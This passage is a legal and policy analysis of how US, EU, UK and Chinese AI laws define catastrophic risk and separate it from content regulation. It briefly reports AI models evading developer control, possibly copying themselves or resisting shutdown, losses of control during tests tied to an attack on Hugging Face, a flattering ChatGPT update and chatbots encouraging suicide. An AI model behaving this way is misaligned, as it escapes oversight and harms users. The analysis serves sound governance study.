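The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, defines "systemic risk" in Article 3(65) without setting a minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. That impact can come from a model's reach, or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

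The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, makes this more concrete. Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, and the code's examples include risks to public mental health and risks from concentration of power.

| Text | Minimum harm | Single incident required | Risks covered |
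|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Yes | Non-public help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; cyberattacks and four listed crimes without meaningful human oversight; evading a developer or user |
| California SB 53 | Same | Yes | Nearly the same, but with "expert-level" help and no cyber weapons |
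| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same | Yes | Closely follows California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Yes | Closely follows California |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(65) | No number; a significant impact on the EU market | No | Harm to health, safety, security, rights or society that can spread at scale |
| EU Code of Practice | No number | No | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; others the developer identifies |

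The European definition leaves fewer gaps, but companies will find it harder to know when they have done enough, because whether an impact is "significant" is more open to argument than whether 51 people died.

### Three invented cases

Suppose a biology graduate spends four months asking a model why his attempts to grow a virus keep failing. The model works out the problem, he releases the virus in an airport, and 6,000 people die over the next year. A court would probably find a single incident because there was one release, even though the deaths occurred in many countries.

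This case depends on the word "publicly" in the July bill, which requires the model's assistance to be "not publicly available". If every fact the model used is in a published paper, the developer would argue that the information was public. The government would answer that the diagnosis was not, because no paper diagnoses this man's failed experiment. The government has the better argument, since a separate clause of the bill already excludes public information, and "assistance" would add little if it meant the same thing.

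In California, the help would have to be expert-level, which is probably easier to prove. If the graduate had been making a vaccine and the virus had escaped by accident, there would be no weapon, and the US definitions would probably not apply. The EU code covers accidents as well as attacks.

In another case, a companion chatbot encourages despairing users to kill themselves, and 300 do so over two years, in separate homes. The risk is foreseeable because the company has read the complaints, and the number of deaths is six times the minimum. But the word "single" excludes the case. A lawyer could argue that the incident was the release of one faulty update, but most courts would probably see 300 incidents.

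The law would still exclude these deaths if "single" were deleted, because encouraging suicide is not usually murder and a chatbot that talks to its users as designed has not evaded anyone's control. Families would have to rely on product liability and consumer protection law. In Europe the same deaths might count as a systemic risk, because the code mentions public mental health.

The last case has no victims at first. Over fifteen years, companies and ministries let AI systems make more and more of their decisions, because the systems are cheaper and usually right. Eventually voters and officials can no longer reverse this, because no one knows how to run the economy without the systems. Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a process like this in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) and argued that it could end in an existential catastrophe.

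Losing political control falls short of the law's minimum level of "damage" because it is not a death, an injury or damage to property. Even if Congress added it to the list of harms, this case would not meet the "incident" requirement, because there was no event, or the "evading" requirement, because people gave up control voluntarily. The EU definition might include it as harm to "society as a whole", though a regulator would struggle to show which model was responsible.

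A frontier regulator's mandate should probably leave this case out, because the remedies are mostly decisions about what governments and companies should delegate, and an office that tests models has no special competence in those. But the July definition therefore does not cover every route to existential catastrophe.

### One floor for 51 casualties and for extinction

Extinction would kill about 160 million times as many people as the definition's minimum death toll. Like the Illinois act, the July bill has no separate tier for extinction, and a single threshold may not work well for harms so different in size.

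The best reason for a low floor is that it gives the regulator authority early. A model that can help kill 60 people with a nerve agent may be a step towards one that can do much worse, and a regulator that had to wait for evidence of an extinction risk might get it too late to act. Weak security and poor control over a model can also lead to disasters of any size, so fixing them to prevent a small disaster reduces the chance of a large one.

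A low threshold of harm also makes a case easier to prove. Testers can check whether a model corrects a mistake in a nerve-agent recipe, and chemists can estimate how many people the agent would kill. Nobody can run a comparable test for human extinction, so a regulator whose authority began only at extinction might lose every case it brought. Courts are wary of regulators who act on dangers they cannot demonstrate. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a federal limit on benzene in workplaces because the safety agency had not first shown that existing exposure posed a significant risk.

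The argument for a separate existential tier starts from the fact that safety regulation usually improves through failure. Investigators study plane crashes, and later models are safer. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry changed how it trained its operators. Nobody would be left to investigate human extinction, so the regulator would have to be right the first time.

Extinction also ends humanity's future, as well as the lives of the people who die in it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than that between peace and the war that kills 99%, because the survivors could rebuild and civilization might last for a very long time. Someone who gives no weight to people not yet born will find this less persuasive, but will still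 have reason to treat an irreversible loss differently from one a society can recover from.

The July bill gives some weight to severity. Its test of benefits against risk considers both probability and magnitude, so extinction would count for more than a 51-casualty accident. But the bill does not specify whether magnitude includes harm to future generations, which could completely change the result. A small office might also spend most of its time on 51-casualty hazards, because those are the ones it can prove.

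A single floor therefore works for deciding which risks the regulator may investigate, but not how it should respond to them. Congress could keep the floor of 50 and add a higher tier for harm that nobody could stop or reverse once it had begun. Irreversibility is a better test than a larger number of deaths, and the EU code already has developers consider how hard a risk would be to reverse. If the regulator had credible evidence that a model might cause irreversible harm, the burden of proof could shift to the developer to show that its safeguards were adequate.

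Almost any powerful technology might cause irreversible harm, so an official could use the tier to stop whatever they disliked. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring specific evidence about the model, such as signs that it can copy itself to other computers or resist being shut down. Congress would also have to write the shift in the burden of proof explicitly into the statute, since courts would be unlikely to infer such a power from general language.

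### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement fits the July definition badly. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes it as a process in which AI systems build, test and improve themselves. A model that does this at its developer's request commits no crime, evades nobody and may not hurt anyone. The danger is that its successors might become very capable before people have checked them, and that humans might lose control of the process.

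Rapid AI development would also undermine the rest of the bill, because its regular reviews may be six months or a year apart. If AI systems could produce a much stronger model in a few weeks, the verifier's report might describe a model the company had already replaced.

Congresswoman Lori Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, 2026, with the full text to follow, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported the next day, in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, that the revision adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement. Jay Obernolte, who led the July bill, has not formally joined the new version.

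The addition followed several warnings that AI was already accelerating AI research. The evaluator METR estimated in a report that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic had doubled in a year, largely because of AI, according to *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026). Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic told prospective shareholders it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. A doubling is still far from a system that improves itself without people, but it does not justify waiting for the Congress after next.

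If a law names recursive self-improvement, legislators first have to define it. Hashim and colleagues define it as the point at which AI can autonomously train a more powerful successor, whereas Axios describes it as a process. Under a broad version of the process definition, every leading developer might already qualify, because AI does part of its research. A law that used Hashim and colleagues' definition might apply only once the dangerous capability existed, and some people think that could happen as soon as summer 2027.

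They must also decide whether self-improvement is a harm in itself or only a route to other harms. The House Rules Committee amendment treats it as a route to other harms. It covers AI that improves itself, or substantially helps other AI do so, only where this creates a reasonable risk of another consequence on its list. This excludes ordinary research tools, but it requires the regulator to predict what a model that does not yet exist would do, and rapid self-improvement makes that difficult.

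Treating it as a separate risk would avoid that prediction only if Congress also dropped the 50-casualty minimum for this category, because no one can say how many people a faster research program will kill. A better criterion might be whether humans still understand and approve each important step in training the next model. Even that would be hard to apply at first. Khan found in June that metrics for recursive self-improvement and loss of control did not yet exist.

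What the regulator can do about the risk also matters more than whether the law names it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, the first to tackle recursive self-improvement directly, although the FRONTIER revision had named it two weeks earlier. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit how quickly a developer's models gain capabilities. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. If it keeps the July bill's structure, developers would have to address recursive self-improvement in their frameworks and the largest would have to let a verifier assess it, but each company would still choose its own threshold for when the research was too dangerous.

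## How laws separate catastrophic risk from content

Content regulation means rules on what people may publish and what software may generate, such as bans on sexual images of children or limits on material that encourages self-harm. Legislators writing a catastrophic-risk mandate usually try to keep the new regulator out of this field. Chatbots produce mostly text, so a vague duty to prevent "harm from AI" could let an official object to almost any answer. The July version of the FRONTIER Act has five features that prevent this, though each has weak points.

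### Five drafting devices

The U.S. House of Representatives text separates catastrophic risk from content mainly through a closed list of dangers. The list covers only help with certain weapons, a few crimes and evading control. It does not include disinformation, bias, defamation or sexual images, and the Under Secretary cannot add them.

The severity floor also excludes most content, because the harm is too small. A fake nude image harms one person, often badly, but falls far short of the floor. If a chatbot spread a false rumor about a bank and depositors panicked and the bank failed, however, the losses could easily exceed the floor, so only the closed list would keep the regulator out. The floor matters more in other cases. For example, an official who disliked a chatbot's politics might argue that it was "evading control" of users who had asked for neutral answers. That argument would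 fail because a slanted answer would not meet the floor of more than 50 people killed.

The bill also describes a model's behavior as conduct. The crime clause covers "engaging in conduct with no meaningful human oversight or intervention" if that conduct would be a crime when "committed by an individual". A campaign manager who asks a model for a dishonest leaflet is supervising it, so the clause does not apply. If an unsupervised AI agent wrote and posted the leaflet, it would still have committed none of the listed crimes. The clause does not completely separate conduct from content, because people usually commit extortion and fraud with words. A regulator investigating a model that had emailed threats to a hospital would have to read the emails, but as evidence of a crime.

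Help with a weapon often consists entirely of information, so the definition excludes information that people can already find "in a substantially similar form" somewhere other than in a foundation model's output. A model that repeats a chemistry textbook therefore falls outside the definition. Foundation models are the broad class that includes frontier models. If their output counted as a public source, one badly guarded chatbot that gave out a dangerous recipe would excuse every other developer whose model did the same.

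Finally, the bill leaves much of content regulation to the states. It preserves their laws protecting minors from AI, including rules on "sexually explicit content", "content promoting self-harm", age verification and parental controls. This clause limits how far the federal law displaces state law, but it does not restrain the federal regulator. Nothing in the July text forbids the Under Secretary to regulate lawful speech. Congress could easily add a sentence like the one it wrote for broadcasting in the Communications Act of 1934, which denies the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) "the power of censorship".

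The clause on sexual and self-harm content covers only minors, which may leave a gap for adults. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to report "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and that phrase is not limited to catastrophic harm. If a state required developers to report every case in which a chatbot encouraged an adult's suicide, a court might find that the federal law displaced the requirement, though the same requirement for teenagers would remain in force. The sponsors probably did not intend this, and could fix it by adding the word "catastrophic".

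The regulator would still have a small role in content. With each new frontier model, a developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use, and may not knowingly misstate them. A company that listed a ban on sexual images, knowing that its model ignored the ban, might face a penalty, but it could avoid the penalty by leaving the ban out of the report.

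### What the attorneys general are suing over

In the United States, state attorneys general handle many of the harms outside the definition by enforcing consumer protection law. By late November 2026, at least eleven states had sued OpenAI, including Texas, whose suit is mentioned in Newsroom America's *Texas Lawsuit Against OpenAI Could Serve as Template for AI Litigation* (2026).

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, and addicted children while collecting their data. It relies on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and on public nuisance, an old legal doctrine against interfering with rights the public shares.

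The deception claim lets Florida act on harmful content by showing that OpenAI misdescribed its product, without showing that any particular answer was unlawful. The complaint compares the company's marketing with evidence of the product's failures. OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers, and Altman promoted one model as a team of doctoral-level experts. The complaint cites a study that found problems in about 45% of chatbots' answers about world events. The nuisance claim may be harder to win. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that nuisance law did not extend to the sale of lawful products.

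Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states filed separately but use the same lawyers, and that their suits share long identical passages. The suits allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others, according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

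The October suits also concern the July attack on Hugging Face, and Idaho's complaint refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". On August 3, the Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026) wrote to Altman about the attack and asked OpenAI to stop the tests that led to it until the company could show that it had them under control. The Iowa Attorney General cited consumer protection and data privacy laws that OpenAI might have broken. Six of the eight states that sued in October had signed the letter.

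California's suit of November 16 centers on the attack, which the state argues was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight (California Attorney General, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). The state also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the state appeared to be singling out the company over a challenge that every major lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

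| Alleged harm | Who alleges it | Would the July FRONTIER definition cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging suicide | Florida and the October states | No; the deaths are separate and the conduct is not a listed crime |
| Helping mass shooters | Florida | No; guns are not listed weapons, and a person commits the crime |
| Dangerous medical advice | October states | No; the injuries are separate and the conduct is not a listed crime |
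| Addicting children and collecting their data | Florida | No; the harm is not mass casualties or property damage |
| Misleading the public about safety | Florida, California and the October states | No, though the bill separately penalizes some false statements |
| Attack on Hugging Face | California and the October states | Probably, as evidence that a much larger attack is foreseeable |

A narrow regulator would therefore leave almost everything in Florida's complaint to consumer law. But in the Hugging Face attack, the states are using consumer law to do a job that a frontier regulator could do better. The caption of California's complaint cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws but not SB 53, its frontier AI law, although unfair competition law lets the state base a claim on violations of other statutes.

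California is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the total would be $400,000. Florida's complaint values the company at more than $850 billion. Courts can also count misleading statements, as a California appeals court did in 2022 when it approved about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive communications about pelvic mesh implants. A penalty calculated that way depends on how widely a company misled people, which may have little to do with how dangerous its experiments were.

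A court order to change OpenAI's practices would be more useful, but a judge has no technical staff to check whether the company's test systems are secure. The FRONTIER Act could also block some orders. It preserves general laws that don't target AI developers, so suits for penalties should still be possible. But it bars states from enforcing an "order" that imposes new auditing duties on a developer, which might rule out requiring OpenAI to let outsiders audit its tests.

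### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain gives frontier testing and content regulation to different bodies. The AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, tests frontier models. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires online services to deal with illegal content and protect children.

The institute's remit was once much wider. When Prime Minister Rishi Sunak set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, its work ranged from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent. In February 2025, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced the new name and said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

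The institute still does some work on content. The same announcement created a criminal misuse team that would study topics including how abusers use AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute's researchers have since published work on political persuasion by chatbots and people's emotional reliance on them. In a statement to Parliament, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government added that risks could come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users. The institute has therefore disclaimed judging lawful speech but still studies its effects, which works for a research body because it cannot punish anyone for what it finds.

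Britain has strong powers over content and very weak ones over catastrophic risk. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher, while the institute relies on developers' cooperation. Even the content powers did not cover all chatbots, because Parliament had written the act mainly for services where people share or search for content. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X after people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualized images of real people. Ofcom could investigate images that spread on X, but said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service. In February the government promised to bring all chatbots under the duties on illegal content.

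The European Union's AI Act covers both catastrophic risk and content. It contains the duties for frontier models and, since December 2, 2026, a ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. According to the European Commission, the ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. National authorities enforce most of the act's bans, while the Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models. Fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for a banned practice, compared with 3% for a breach of the frontier duties. The size of the possible harm cannot justify that difference, though it is easier to tell whether an app makes fake nudes than whether a safeguard against bioweapons is good enough.

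The EU's Digital Services Act applies alongside the AI Act. It requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce several risks, including illegal content and harm to minors or elections. To prevent duplicate work, the AI Act's preamble provides that if a large platform has built a model into its service and managed the risks under the Digital Services Act, the authorities presume it has met the corresponding AI Act duties. The presumption ends if they find significant systemic risks that the Digital Services Act does not cover. A model that gives harmful advice on a platform might therefore be handled mainly under the Digital Services Act, but also under the AI Act if it helped someone make a virus.

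China combines the two subjects more fully in one regulator, although other ministries share some of the work. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which censors the internet, led work on the country's 2023 rules for public generative AI services, which require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. A 2024 technical standard for these services lists 31 risks in the content they generate or learn from, including subversion, discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. The list does not include help with a biological weapon or a model escaping control. A safety framework that Chinese standards bodies published under the regulator's direction in September 2025 discusses both, but it is only guidance.

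This may show that regulating content crowds out work on catastrophic risk when one body handles both. But the evidence is weak, because the regulator was already a censor when it took on AI, and the most capable models were American.

### A narrow or a broad mandate

The most practical reason for a narrow mandate is to keep the regulator's attention on catastrophic risk. Complaints about content would arrive every day, with named victims and journalists asking what the regulator had done, while catastrophic risk produces few complaints before a catastrophe happens. An office with a few dozen specialists and both duties would probably end up spending most of its time on the complaints, even if each decision to do so was reasonable.

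A narrow bill is also easier to pass. The FRONTIER Act's original sponsors were three Republicans and three Democrats, who would be unlikely to agree on a speech code for chatbots. Jay Obernolte's office quotes the Democrat Scott Peters calling the act a "targeted bill". Another Democratic sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, said it was "only the first step" and that Congress needed a bill that could pass. Lori Trahan's office pointed out that narrowing the bill also won Public Knowledge's support.

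The most important reason to keep content out of the mandate is that a regulator with authority over content can put pressure on political speech without issuing an order. The FCC is an example, even though its statute bans censorship. In September 2025 its chairman, Brendan Carr, criticized a monologue by the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel and told broadcasters that "we can do this the easy way or the hard way". ABC, whose stations need FCC licenses, suspended the show for about a week. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a frontier model, which is a more serious threat than a delayed license. If the mandate also covered misinformation, a company would have good reason to make its chatbot's answers about the president more polite. A narrow mandate makes such threats less credible, though still possible, because the company's lawyers can point to the definition of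 catastrophic risk.

Content powers can also draw unrelated safety work into disputes about speech. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act for transparency failures and a misleading verification badge. American officials called the fine censorship, and the State Department later barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the United States. The Commission department that enforces the Digital Services Act also contains the AI Office, so American officials who distrust the department may be less willing to cooperate with the AI Office on frontier models.

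A narrow federal mandate would not remove political pressure at the state level. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general demanded documents from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta after chatbots ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. The attorney general acted under the state's consumer protection law, the same kind of law that other states now use in response to suicides. The FRONTIER Act would leave such laws in place.

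Supporters of a broad mandate point out that the same models cause both kinds of harm. A developer's choices about how one model behaves can affect both a teenager's conversation and an autonomous agent's actions. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Its pre-release tests had not caught the problem, and the company later acknowledged that such behavior could raise concerns about mental health. An evaluator looking only for bioweapons and cyberattacks would have had no reason to stop the update, though one who noticed the flattery might have learned something useful about how training for users' approval can go wrong.

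If legislators treat a frontier law as their answer to AI, people harmed by biased or false output may also wait a long time for a law that helps them. These people already exist, whereas nobody knows how many people a future catastrophe would kill. When Britain narrowed its institute's remit, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change "disappointing", UKTN (2025) reported. Consumer law can help those harmed, but slowly. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over harm to children, almost three years after dozens of states sued it.

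Split authority also leaves gaps, as Ofcom found with Grok. A case in which a chatbot helps a shooter falls outside the July definition, and a state may struggle to fit it into a law about deceptive advertising. Each regulator can reasonably assume that the other is responsible. A broad mandate would solve this, but it would give one politically appointed official authority over both weapons and speech.

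That drawback seems too serious to accept, particularly where the official can shut down a model. Most of the benefit of a broad mandate comes from having the same experts see both kinds of evidence, and Congress could get much of that benefit by requiring the regulator to share what it finds. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had a similar arrangement with the federal workplace safety agency since 1988. An inspector who notices an ordinary hazard at a reactor, such as a missing guardrail, tells the plant's managers and, if the hazard is serious, the workplace safety agency.

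The July bill has no equivalent. It requires the Under Secretary to limit access to developers' incident and risk reports to staff with "a specific need to know". State attorneys general may opt in to receive reports, but those reports concern catastrophic risk. An official who learned from a developer's files that its chatbot was coaching users in suicide would have no duty to tell anyone. A referral clause could require the official to pass such evidence to the responsible authority, without giving the frontier regulator any power over the content.

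## Model outputs that are both speech and hazard

Dividing harms between a frontier regulator and the authorities that handle content works badly when a model's answer helps someone build a weapon or when a model manipulates people on a large scale. Either could be catastrophic, even though the model only produces words. In the United States, a regulator that acted against those words would have to satisfy the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech but does not bind private companies. A developer may therefore train its model to refuse any question it chooses, but a statute requiring the refusal raises a First Amendment difficulty.

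### Whether a chatbot's answer is speech

No US appeals court appears to have decided whether the First Amendment protects what an AI model writes. The best-known ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a mother sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to its chatbot, killed himself. A federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds, writing that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech, according to the free-speech group FIRE. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive that output, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. *The Listener's First Amendment* notes that the parties settled in January 2026, before any higher court could review the ruling.

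Other cases have not settled the question either. When xAI challenged Minnesota's ban on software that makes fake nude images, the judge refused to block the law because the company had waited almost three months to sue, according to Techdirt's *Judge* (2026). He did not rule on the free-speech argument. The question has also come up in litigation over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*), while a widow argues that the First Amendment does not protect the company from her suit (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

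Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, bases the argument for protection on users' right to receive information and developers' right to make editorial choices, so it does not depend on a chatbot having rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad, whether or not its foreign authors had any rights. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it treated a social network's decisions about which posts to show as expression. Barthold compares those decisions to a developer's choice of training data and guardrails. The comparison is weaker where nobody chose the particular answer. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt in *Moody* about platforms that let an AI tool decide what to remove.

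Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center took a middle position at a September panel of the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), saying that some of what developers do is expressive, a lot of it is not, and the hard part is telling which is which. That seems right, but legislators should still draft as if courts will protect most answers, because the whole rule could fail if they assume the opposite and are wrong. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) describes another worrying consequence of assuming the opposite, which is that the government would have "almost limitless power" over what AI may tell people.

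### What the government may do about dangerous information

The government can restrict protected speech, but a rule that depends on the topic or message is hard to defend. Courts call such a rule content-based and usually apply strict scrutiny. The government must then show that the rule serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, and few laws pass this test. In October, Judge Tallman (2026) applied it in *CA Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* to a California law that barred employers from punishing workers who skipped meetings about politics or religion. The law was content-based because it applied only when the employer discussed those subjects, and the court kept the law blocked. A rule that applied only to answers about pathogens would be content-based for the same reason.

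Such a rule might still survive, because no interest is more compelling than preventing mass death. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving foreign terrorist groups training and expert advice, even though the plaintiffs wanted to teach one group to settle disputes peacefully. The Court gave weight to the government's judgment about national security. But that law covered help coordinated with organizations the government had named, whereas a chatbot's users are mostly strangers, and nearly all who ask about viruses are students, doctors or curious people.

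Two older exceptions let the government punish speech without passing strict scrutiny, but neither fits a chatbot well. The first is incitement. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government may punish a call to break the law only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Weapon instructions usually don't urge anyone to break the law, and a person may need months to use them.

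The second exception is speech integral to crime, such as an offer to sell stolen goods. The Fourth Circuit used similar reasoning in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a case about the book *Hit Man*. A contract killer had followed many of its instructions when he murdered three people in Maryland. The victims' families sued the publisher for aiding the murders, and the court held that the First Amendment did not bar the suit. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and in 1999 the publisher settled for a large sum and agreed to stop selling the book.

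*Rice* is a weaker precedent against AI developers than it looks, because the publisher had agreed for the sake of argument that it intended the book to help criminals. It did so to get an early ruling on the constitutional question. A developer that trains its model to refuse weapon questions has no such intent, and nobody has established whether a model can have intent. Federal law has a similar limit. Since 1999, it has been a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends a violent crime or knows that the student does.

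Publishers usually win lawsuits over harm caused by their content if they did not intend the harm. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had picked with the help of an encyclopedia. The Ninth Circuit refused to treat the information in the book as a defective product. A chatbot, unlike an encyclopedia, can answer follow-up questions and correct a user's mistakes, which makes its help with a weapon more dangerous.

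The closest precedent for a dangerous answer from an AI model is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to secrets and had worked from public sources and interviews. A federal judge in Wisconsin issued a prior restraint, an order barring publication that courts normally allow only in extreme cases. The judge accepted that the article was not a construction manual but thought it might help a country build a bomb sooner. He wrote that wrongly allowing publication could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all", whereas wrongly barring it would harm free speech.

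Six months later a newspaper in the same city printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* ran the article that November. No appeals court ruled on the order, so it has limited authority as precedent. The order also became useless once another source had published the information, as would an order against one AI developer if a rival's model gave the same answer.

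### Three rules for weapons assistance

A regulator could ban the answer itself, require safeguards against a class of assistance, or make the developer publish its assessment of the risk.

| Rule | Main constitutional objection | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ban an answer | It restricts speech by topic and may be a prior restraint | It covers only non-public technical help with mass-casualty weapons |
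| Require safeguards | It controls the developer's editorial choices indirectly | It limits what a product can do and leaves the method to the developer |
| Require a published assessment | It compels the company to give opinions on a contested subject | It requires facts about the company's own product |

A ban is the hardest rule to write, though it is the easiest to understand. A precise description of the forbidden answer would help people who wanted to make a weapon, while a vague phrase such as "dangerous biology" would lead developers to refuse far more than necessary. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* predicts that broad liability for chatbot advice would also cause excessive refusals, and that some of the information users find most useful would be withheld first. Limiting the ban to help that is not publicly available would reduce the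 problem, but the regulator would still have to judge answers one at a time, often by arguing about what a specialist could have found in a library.

Safeguards are easier to defend because many of them don't affect what anyone says, such as screening customers or watching for accounts that repeatedly probe the model's limits. Others, such as training a model to refuse, do affect its answers. Barthold's argument about guardrails applies to these, since a law that dictates how a model must respond interferes with the developer's design. The best precedent for the regulator is *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which a magazine posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that computer code is speech, but upheld the order against posting the program because the order was aimed at what the program did. The court applied intermediate scrutiny, a test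 that is easier for the government to meet and requires a substantial interest and a reasonably close fit.

The analogy is imperfect because a recipe, unlike a DVD program, works only if somebody understands it. A safeguard rule would therefore be safest if the regulator judged the whole system. Suppose testers make 1,000 skilled attempts to get prohibited help and succeed 30 times. The regulator could require a lower rate without ruling on any real conversation or saying how the developer must achieve it. If it fined the developer for each bad answer, courts would probably see the rule as a ban.

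### Making developers publish their risk assessments

The First Amendment also protects a right not to speak, so even a publication requirement, which looks like the mildest rule, has run into trouble in court. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests. Courts apply strict scrutiny by default and intermediate scrutiny if the disclosure counts as commercial speech. The easiest test to pass, from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), covers "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures that are reasonably related to the government's interest and not unduly burdensome. Judges disagree about how far *Zauderer* extends, and some would limit it to correcting misleading advertisements.

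In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that made social networks report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and misinformation. A lower court had upheld the law under *Zauderer*. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reporting requirement because it forced companies to take positions on intensely debated subjects. The court suggested that a state could require companies to publish their existing moderation policies. California settled in February 2025 and accepted that it could not enforce the disputed parts.

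The ruling in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* on November 9, 2026, is more worrying for AI laws because it concerned risk. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that a divided Ninth Circuit panel let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The judges found those reports factual and useful to investors, and credited studies in which such reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%. But they held that a duty to report emissions by suppliers and customers was probably unconstitutional, because it concerned "diffuse third-party conduct". They reached the same conclusion about a second California climate law, which requires reports on climate-related financial risk and which they thought made companies answer "a speculative and contested policy question".

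Much of a frontier developer's risk assessment resembles the reports the court blocked. The July FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives would make developers publish the results of every catastrophic-risk assessment they conduct under their own frameworks. Test scores and counts of security breaches are facts about the company's own product, like figures on its emissions, but an estimate of the chance that a terrorist will misuse the model is a prediction about what a stranger will do. Companies could argue that such an estimate is as speculative as a climate forecast, and they could cite the public dispute over whether AI poses a catastrophic risk at all.

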